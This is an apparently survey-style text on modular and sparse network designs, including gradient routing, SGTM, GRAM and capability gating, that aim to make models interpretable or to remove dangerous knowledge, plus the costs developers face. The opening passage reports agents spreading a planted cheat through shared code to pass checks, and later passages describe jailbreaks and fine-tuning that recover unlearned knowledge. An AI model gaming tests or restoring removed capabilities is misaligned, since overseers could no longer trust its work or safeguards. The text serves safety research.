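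Vaid's agents all did the same job, and most experiments began with a planted cheat, so the experiments don't test Drexler's open agency directly. They do show that developers can't establish the safety of a team by testing each model alone. Readable messages did not solve the problem either, because the cheat spread through code that anyone could read. Separate parts did give developers places to intervene. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file stops the spread. A developer could also replace the model. None of these measures requires understanding what happens inside a network.

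### Training a network to form clusters

The remaining proposals do try to make the inside of a network understandable. Ordinary networks show some natural clustering of their connections, but it is weak. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to divide more cleanly. They assigned the neurons on each side of a layer's weight matrix to clusters and measured how much of the squared connection strength stayed inside a cluster:

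$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}$$

If the connections inside clusters have strengths 3 and 3 and those between clusters have strengths 1 and 1, then $C$ is 18/20, or 0.9. Training lowers the usual error $L_{\text{CE}}$ while raising $C$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the clustering counts. Calculating $C$ takes one pass over the weights, so this adds little work to training.

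An ordinary image classifier divided into two clusters had a $C$ of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Golechha and colleagues made networks far more clustered by training them with the new objective. A small transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) perfectly while every component became completely clustered.

Clustering did not make the parts more specialised, however. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, one cluster was necessary and sufficient to recognise trucks, but arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network specialised just as much. When the language model Gemma was trained on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary version had blocks that specialised in a category of question, and the clustered version answered less accurately. An earlier version of the paper reported that clustering produced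 specialised modules, but the revision withdrew that claim.

Clustering shrank circuits, the parts of a network that produce particular behaviours. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. Connections between clusters made up less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so deleting them cannot explain the difference. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but clustering would have been little help to a developer who wanted a removable module for recognising trucks.

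### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections much more severely, without assigning neurons to groups. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, the program kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix. With a limit of two, for example, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7 from the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7. The limit tightened gradually during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread a concept across many neurons.

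To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A program searched for the fewest components that could do each task while holding all the others at their average activity. For the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

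The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and a person can follow the whole calculation. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A circuit for nested lists gave stronger evidence that Gao and colleagues understood the model. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply a list is nested. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would make it close too many. Both inputs caused the predicted errors, the first even in the complete model. By contrast, people who read the intermediate steps of a neural module network could predict its mistakes only slightly better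 than by guessing.

Deleting one of these circuits badly damaged performance on its task, and keeping only that circuit preserved performance. But the circuits are not necessarily removable modules. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so deleting them could easily harm other abilities. More complicated tasks also used components that did several jobs.

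Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Part of the reason is the hardware problem that held back earlier modular designs. A model with a million non-zero weights may spread them over a billion positions, and standard processors multiply the zeros too. Better software could reduce the extra compute, but the researchers doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones or reach frontier capabilities.

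They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small components that convert one model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's internal representation of the quotation mark from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. If this works for larger models, a developer could limit sparse training to a narrow set of behaviours, such as deception. The published results are preliminary and concern a four-layer model.

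### Attempts at larger scale

Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists this as a challenge.

Even small sparse models remain mostly unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights and had a language model describe the text on which each deletion mattered. They then restored the weight only where the description applied. For example, if deleting a weight raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10 and restoring it in the described places lowers the error to 2.01, the description accounts for 90% of the effect. A good description also had to leave little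 of the effect outside the places it described, and to keep working on new text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helped, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable short description. Some of these weights may matter only in combination with others, which this test would miss.

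A less severe restriction has worked on a much larger model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, left the weights dense and reduced the links through which attention passes information between tokens. They added a gate to every link and trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its error below a set limit. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter language model, kept only 0.44% of its links. Its error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and its scores on standard tests largely held.

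In the models studied, circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The method starts from a finished model and can use a LoRA adapter, so a developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. This makes it far more practical than training a weight-sparse model from scratch. However, it explains less, because the feed-forward layers remain as dense as before, and knowing which tokens exchange information doesn't show what those layers do with it.

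## Removable modules for dangerous knowledge

If a network's most dangerous knowledge sits in one known part, a developer may not need to trace the whole network. Several recent methods try to put that knowledge in one part during training. The developer could then delete that part from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for users such as vetted virologists. In small models, this works about as well as never training on the dangerous text, and better when many of the labels marking that text are missing. But when the labels are complete, a simpler design does about equally well: LoRA adapters added to a model trained on filtered data.

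### Hiding knowledge and leaving it out

The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or a little fine-tuning can bring it out. Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge itself, but they often leave much of it behind. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore what 12 unlearning methods were meant to remove from image classifiers, and largely succeeded with most of them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back what a model had supposedly forgotten, so attackers may not even need the dangerous material.

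Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models were too small to have dangerous abilities. A classifier labelled every token in the training text as medical or not. The training program then either ignored the error on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. Filtering by token catches short passages inside harmless documents, which can be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, for instance, learned some basic French from phrases quoted on English web pages.

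The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to using 1/30 of the compute. The effect of filtering grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but were not noticeably worse at other subjects. Rathi and Radford also found that refusal training worked better on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one, despite a common worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about.

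Filtering withholds the same knowledge from every user, so a developer who wants five versions with different knowledge has to pay for five training runs. It also depends on good labels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Given 1,000 hazardous documents, it would miss 20 and discard about 1,250 harmless ones along with the other 980.

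### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, kept all the data in training but controlled which parameters each piece of it could change. A training program normally finds the gradient by working backwards from the error through every step of the network's calculation. Gradient routing multiplies the signal by a mask along the way:

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

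Here $L$ is the error, $v$ is the output of one step, and the sum covers every later step $u$ that uses $v$ directly. The tilde marks a masked gradient. The developer sets each $\alpha$ according to the data. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training, and an $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient. The forward calculation doesn't change, so the whole network still contributes to each prediction even when only part of it learns from the result.

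For example, a tiny network might compute $y = (w + d)\,x$, where $w$ is a general weight that starts at 2, and $d$ is a weight that starts at 0 and that the developer may later delete. A dangerous training example has an input of 1 and a target output of 6. Ordinary training would raise both weights by 2. If the mask blocks updates to $w$, training raises $d$ to 4. The output is then 6, and deleting $d$ returns it to 2.

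For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add new neurons to some layers of an untrained network.
2. Train the network on all the data, but reduce or even reverse the updates that dangerous text makes to the original neurons in those layers.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

The researchers first tried gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland stood in for dangerous knowledge. When every such story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's knowledge of trees than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 tree stories. However, gradient routing also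 made the model worse at other stories, and more so when they routed more text.

The same weakness was clearer in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss (the prediction error) by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion was not selective. A difference appeared only after 32 steps of repair on web text, followed by retraining on two of the hazardous papers. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on the papers and 0.03 above it on web text.

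### Absorption

When labels are missing, gradient routing can work better than filtering because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose the tiny network is trained on the dangerous example again after $d$ has reached 4, this time without a label. The output is already correct, so the error is zero and neither weight changes. If a filter missed the same example, an ordinary network would train on it, and its only weight would rise from 2 to 6.

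In a real network, the labelled text first creates features in the marked region. These then help predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error to drive the same learning elsewhere. But if the unlabelled example had come first in the tiny network, both weights would have risen by 2, and deleting $d$ would have removed only half of what the network had learned.

Absorption can reach well beyond the labelled data. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal vectors. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with the same position, although nobody had routed them. This helps if the related material is dangerous too, but a marked region could presumably also absorb harmless material that a developer wants to keep.

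DEMix, which gives each domain its own expert, did not show absorption. Its expert for tree stories never ran on unlabelled stories, so it could not reduce the model's error on them, and the other expert learned about trees instead. When any labels were missing, deleting the tree expert made the model better at tree stories. Absorption therefore requires the removable part to run on unlabelled text.

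### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They marked one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in every block of a transformer, then applied these rules:

| Training text | Marked parameters | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Run and learn | Runs but does not learn |
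| Labelled as other subjects | Switched off | Runs and learns |
| Unlabelled | Run and learn | Runs and learns |

The second rule trains the network to work without the marked parameters, so it needs no repair after they are removed. The third rule allows absorption. SGTM also blocks only the final updates to the parameters, whereas the earlier version cut off the error signal as it passed through a layer, which also disturbed learning in the layers before it.

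For the main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens from English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to be removed. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. For comparison, they trained one model with the biology articles filtered out and another with a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, where 40% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 40% less compute.

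| Subject | SGTM | Biology filtered out | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5% to 6% | −10% | −15% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Biology, where a high penalty is the aim | 99% | 95% | 96% |

SGTM needed about 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same loss on general knowledge. Its disadvantage against filtering is larger, because filtering left compute for training on more general text. But SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects. Absorption is a good explanation of how the model could learn from medical articles, which contain some biology, without keeping all of that biology.

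The researchers then fine-tuned each whole network on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, an ordinary unlearning method | 13 million |
| Biology filtered out | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text as the model first learned from. Some of SGTM's resistance may be due to its being a slightly worse model. Its advantage over a biology-filtered model that had stopped training early, at the same general loss as SGTM, disappeared in the later stages of relearning.

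Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more directly in models that learned English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage rate was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

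Filtering has a leakage rate of 1 by definition, because every missed token counts in full. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

SGTM is less suitable for a developer who also wants a version that keeps the knowledge. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model already had an 85% compute penalty on biology, probably because so few parameters could learn from the labelled articles. Letting those articles update some of the shared parameters greatly improved the full model's knowledge of biology, and deletion still removed much of that knowledge.

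### One model with several removable subjects

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to produce good versions with and without each subject. Every feed-forward block has a large core module and a small auxiliary module for each sensitive domain:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the auxiliary modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no learned router, so it avoids the problem of training a router and modules together. The labels set the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards. In the main experiment, training worked as follows:

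| Batch of text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random auxiliary module in 20% of batches | Everything that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, and the shared parameters half the time |

The shared parameters are the core, the attention layers and the embeddings. Turning on a random module now and then stops general performance from depending on which modules are active.

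GRAM's results use a measure called the compute ratio, which asks how far through its training an ordinary model had to go to reach the same loss:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{steps the ordinary model needs to reach this loss}}{\text{steps it needs to reach its own final loss}}$$

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology after $s$ steps is $5s^{-0.1}$, which gives a final loss of 1.99. If a GRAM model has a loss of 2.09 without its virology module, the ordinary model reached that level after about 6,100 steps, so the ratio is 0.61. A loss only 5% higher therefore lowers the ratio by 39%. This doesn't mean that the GRAM model has lost 39% of its virology knowledge, since a model partway through training can already know a good deal.

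Roland and colleagues first trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories and made four of the 48 topics removable. The best ratio is near 1 for general and kept topics, and low for removed topics.

| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
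| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics missing from their training data, presumably because children's stories share so much language. The models' continuations of a story show the difference more clearly. Given an opening about a strange whirring noise outside a house, the ordinary model continued with a spaceship and a green alien, while GRAM without its alien module wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

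The same stories show that separation reduces performance. When text on the removable topics never updated the shared parameters, GRAM scored 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When that text always updated them, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Blocking transfer between tasks hurt earlier modular designs in a similar way, but GRAM's developers can choose how much performance to give up.

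The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They learned from 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One GRAM model closely matched five separately filtered models at a fifth of their total training compute. Four modules that can each be on or off give

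$$2^4 = 16$$

configurations, and a developer who relied on filtering would need a separate training run for each.

The removal also held up when Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from the removed domain, while MaxEnt's removal mostly did not. But this was a weak attack, using only 1.3% as much text as each domain had in training. The researchers expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

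They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with a single run at each of the two largest. GRAM, LoRA and filtering performed similarly at every size. All these models kept virology and had cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp removed. As the models grew, they fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed domains. But the larger models were still better at those domains than the smaller ones in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in a plain-language account of the work. That absolute level matters more for misuse than the gap does.

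### LoRA does almost as well

In the simpler LoRA version of this idea, a developer filters the dangerous text out of the base model's training data, then trains a separate adapter on each dangerous domain. Leaving out an adapter removes its domain as completely as filtering does.

On most measures in the 800-million-parameter experiment, LoRA matched GRAM. Roland and colleagues had warned that adapters might be too small to learn so much, but the adapters had enough capacity for 40 million tokens per domain. The researchers acknowledge that small datasets and a single training pass suited LoRA. They also built GRAM with LoRA-style modules, and trained adapters shaped like GRAM's modules on a filtered base. Module shape made little difference to either method, so any advantage GRAM has must come from how it trains.

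GRAM's modules worked better together than LoRA adapters did. With all four modules on, GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, whereas turning on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better, which is more puzzling because they never trained all four together in this experiment.

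In the other situation, the researchers hid half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM ran and updated all its modules on it. On the removed domains, where lower is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and both filtering and LoRA scored 0.85. On general text, where higher is better, GRAM scored slightly worse than filtering, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

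This is the best argument for GRAM over LoRA, but it comes from a favourable test. Roland and colleagues had to make the auxiliary modules much smaller to get good results, so a developer might have to know roughly how unreliable the labels are before choosing the design. They also hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as papers that describe a dangerous method in unusual terms. A module trained only on obvious examples may not absorb those. Until someone tests that, LoRA looks like the better choice for a developer who has reliable labels and whose users each need only one extra domain.

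### Restrictions for each user

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) tried to set separate restrictions for each user without giving any subject its own module. They rewrote 84 weight matrices in Qwen3-1.7B, each as a product of two smaller matrices, much as LoRA writes its updates. They then trained the model to keep working without some of the later components of a product. Each of the 84 matrices has ten settings, which makes $10^{84}$ possible configurations. For each dangerous subject, they searched for settings that make the model's answers on that subject worse but keep it useful for everything else.

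A user under two restrictions gets the lower setting at every place. If the biology restriction sets two places to 10 and 4, and the chemistry restriction sets them to 6 and 10, the user gets 6 and 4. Vanagas and colleagues chose the settings using half of their test questions and measured the results on the other half. They also repeated the work on a second model.

The restrictions mostly kept working when combined. In 180 comparisons on Qwen3-1.7B, adding further restrictions weakened an existing one only 35 times, never by more than 2.4 percentage points, and on average made the model slightly worse at the dangerous subject. But combining restrictions can also make a model fail harmless questions that it answers correctly under each one alone. Suppose a model scores the right answer 3 points above the next-best answer, and each restriction lowers that margin by 2. Either restriction alone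 leaves a margin of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but both together leave a margin of −1, so it answers wrongly. Vanagas and colleagues found this for 3 of the 92 questions on neighbouring subjects that the model had answered correctly under each restriction alone. They also proved that no general rule limits the damage, so a developer would have to test every combination that users might receive.

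The individual restrictions were weak as well. Their effect on new questions was at most half their effect on the questions used for the search, and no setting restricted cybersecurity without making the model's ordinary text too much worse. The method also protects only against people who query the model. Anyone with the weights could restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning, which would be harder if a module had been deleted.

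### What remains untested

Dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge, whatever the method. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and that removing an ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment suggests how large the harm could be. GRAM's virology module learned from virology papers in general, so deleting it would presumably also remove knowledge that helps people develop vaccines.

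*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) similarly argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. It proposes placing a marker before hazardous sentences in the training text so that the model can learn which questions to refuse. This may better protect the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

Deleting a module also can't stop someone from supplying the missing information in a prompt. In the comments on a summary by Roland and colleagues, one person asked whether removal would still help once models could work out the missing knowledge. Someone replied that it would, because the user would need more compute and the developer of a closed model could monitor prompts for suspicious material. Both obstacles are weaker for a model whose weights are public. A thief who copied the developer's complete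 model would get the dangerous modules too.

The experiments are also small. SGTM's largest model has 254 million parameters and GRAM's has 5 billion, while leading developers' models are far larger. Researchers have so far evaluated both methods mainly by loss, which measures how well a model predicts text about a subject, not whether it can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. There is better evidence that filtering reduces a model's abilities, since it lowered medical exam scores to about chance.

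Neither SGTM nor GRAM has gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues write that this training could strengthen or erode the separation. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since used gradient routing at this stage on models with up to 32 billion parameters. However, they removed unwanted behaviour that the models were learning during that training, not knowledge from pretraining.

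## Will developers pay for modularity that serves safety?

Removable modules have worked in small experiments, but a company that trains large commercial models has to want them enough to accept their cost. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines an alignment tax, or safety tax, as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. The term also fits safeguards against misuse, such as a removable virology module. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and making it smaller.

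A modular design can cost a developer compute, performance, engineering effort and time. These are partly interchangeable. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and the developer's compute doubles every six months. A design that needs 5% more compute then costs an extra $25 million. If the budget is fixed, the developer instead falls behind by

$$\log_2(1.05) \times 6 \text{ months} \approx 0.4 \text{ months}$$

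or about 13 days. A design that needed 100 times the compute would cost $50 billion, or put the developer more than three years behind.

### What the designs cost

The table gives one measured drawback for each design. The models differ in size and the researchers measured different things, so the table doesn't rank the designs.

| Design | Size of the model | Measured cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
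| NULLs | 1 billion parameters | None detected (56.0% against 55.5% on four tests) | Standard transformer |
| GRAM | 800 million | Up to 10% more active parameters in the feed-forward blocks | Standard transformer with the same training compute |
| SGTM | 254 million | 5% to 6% more training compute | Standard transformer |
| EMO | 14 billion, 1 billion active | Up to 1.9 points on five groups of tests | Standard mixture-of-experts model |
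| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times as much compute | Ordinary models of similar ability |

Only the last of these is clearly too expensive for a commercial model, but a research budget might cover what Gao and colleagues propose. They suggest building a series of weight-sparse transformers up to the ability of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and using what they learn to guide the study of stronger models.

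Developers pay for training compute once, but extra active parameters add to the cost of every answer. Each GRAM module is a tenth as wide as the core, so serving a customer with one module uses 10% more feed-forward parameters than the core alone, and serving a customer with all four uses 40% more. Adding topics seems to have little effect on general performance. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics in a small story model from 4 to 20, its compute ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88.

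Some designs also save money elsewhere. EMO, for example, needs less memory when a customer uses it for only one subject. *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility that a safety measure could pay for itself in this way.

Engineering effort is the hardest part to estimate. Ghosal and colleagues needed only one extra line of code in each feed-forward block to multiply the neurons' activity by a mask. But the training software also has to track the source of every document and prevent information from passing between documents in the same training sequence. Once the model is in use, the developer needs a way to choose which source's neurons to switch on. Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on simpler transformers than the mixture-of-experts models that developers now favour, so a company using those models would first have to make SGTM's masks work with a learned router.

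### Why the old pressure still applies

Monolithic networks usually won because people compared accuracy, and customers still do. Anthropic's current way of restricting knowledge gives an idea of how large a drop in performance they might notice. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use, are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Whenever Fable's safeguards stopped a cybersecurity task during testing, an older, weaker model finished it. The safeguards therefore probably explain much of the gap, though some of it may be chance.

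Customers had complained about these safeguards, along with price and data retention, and Anthropic responded by making the safeguards more precise. In its coding product, the new cybersecurity safeguards trigger about 60% less often per session than the previous model's. A company under that kind of pressure has little reason to accept further losses voluntarily. Still, Anthropic accepted this gap, which is larger than any of EMO's, because it considered the risk serious. So losing a few points of performance can't be the only obstacle to modular designs.

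The bigger obstacle is that a developer can usually get similar protection more cheaply. Let $C$ be the cost of an ordinary training run, $k$ the number of versions with different knowledge that the developer wants, $t$ the extra compute for a modular run as a share of $C$, and $E$ the cost of the extra engineering. Separately filtered models cost $kC$ and a modular run costs $(1+t)C + E$, so modules are cheaper when

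$$E < (k - 1 - t)\,C$$

For a single version, the right-hand side is negative, so filtering is always cheaper. For two versions, with $t$ at 5% and a $500 million training run, the developer could spend up to $475 million on engineering and still save money. For five versions, the limit is almost $2 billion.

Adding adapters to a filtered model removes most of this advantage, because each adapter costs far less than another training run. The case for modules then depends on whether they handle missing labels better or work better in combination, as GRAM's did.

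Large developers already seem comfortable with filtering. Shilov and colleagues write that large developers increasingly filter their pretraining data, and cite documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including the model card for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also describes filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data, but as earlier research rather than a feature of a particular product. This is reasonable evidence that filtering fits into existing training methods, but much weaker evidence about how thoroughly any company filters the data for the models it sells.

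Classifiers are also easier to correct than modular models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Within weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. As a result, about 85% fewer biology-related requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. If the developer of a modular model labels the wrong text as dangerous, it may have to repeat pretraining to fix the mistake.

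The people closest to GRAM are cautious about using it in production. Roland and colleagues write that doing so would take significant effort and add complexity that developers "may prefer to avoid". Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. This may partly be because the method is new. Waymo did keep a separate safety check in a competitive market, but that check examines the main model's output, so adding it did not require a new way of training the model.

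### Different access for different customers

Developers have more reason to build modular models when separability is part of what the customer buys. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began giving vetted customers more help with dangerous subjects than the public gets, which is the use GRAM's designers had in mind.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By May the programme had three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published software flaw, while the same model with trusted access wrote one for testing. The model with trusted access would not run the attack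 against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for the most closely vetted users, would.

Demand for such access seems real. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes an urgent debate in Silicon Valley and the White House about keeping these abilities away from bad actors. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI began letting security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their own products. AI companies have since begun offering similar access in biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access to the GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners, and Anthropic has enrolled the first scientists in its own programme.

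None of the programmes that the companies describe in detail uses removable modules. OpenAI loosens its classifiers for approved users, and trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, without intending to make it much more capable. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. The public versions therefore still contain the restricted knowledge. So customers want different levels of access, but they have not yet required separable weights.

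Modules could have an advantage over classifiers, because a model that lacked the dangerous knowledge should need less monitoring. Anthropic concedes that existing safeguards are hard to make robust without making the model worse at harmless requests. These safeguards also depend on monitoring customers, which many businesses dislike. OpenAI may limit its permissive models where it keeps no customer data or can see little about the user. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that detects misuse while their data stays in storage they control. Nobody has published an estimate of what less monitoring would save, but it might matter more to a bank or a hospital than a small loss in test scores.

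However, removing a module is an imprecise way to restrict biology. After the August update, Fable 5 could explain laboratory results while still blocking questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. A blocked question went to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that could often still help. A model without its virology module would be worse at virology, and might answer a harmless question badly without any warning. The developer would probably still want a classifier to recognise such questions and send them to another model. Shilov and colleagues see removal as one layer of defence among several, which makes sense for security but means the developer pays for both the modules and the classifier.

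### Published weights and removal requests

Classifiers offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that developers can't withdraw published weights and find it very hard to monitor their use. Reports had suggested that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed such a ban and argued for testing instead. He added that there may be promising ways to make open-weight models safer, such as modular training.

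This is the most prominent endorsement of the idea so far, but it has little commercial significance. A correction on 28 July made clear that the research Amodei cited was partly Anthropic's own. Anthropic also doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so other companies would have to pay for the safeguard he recommended.

Whether developers should adopt modularity for safety depends on how many versions of a model they need. A developer that only publishes weights needs one version, and filtering is enough. A developer that publishes one version and sells a more knowledgeable one through its own service needs two. It could train a single GRAM model and delete the dangerous modules from the published copy, as Roland and colleagues suggest, but publishing a filtered model and keeping the adapters private would be simpler.

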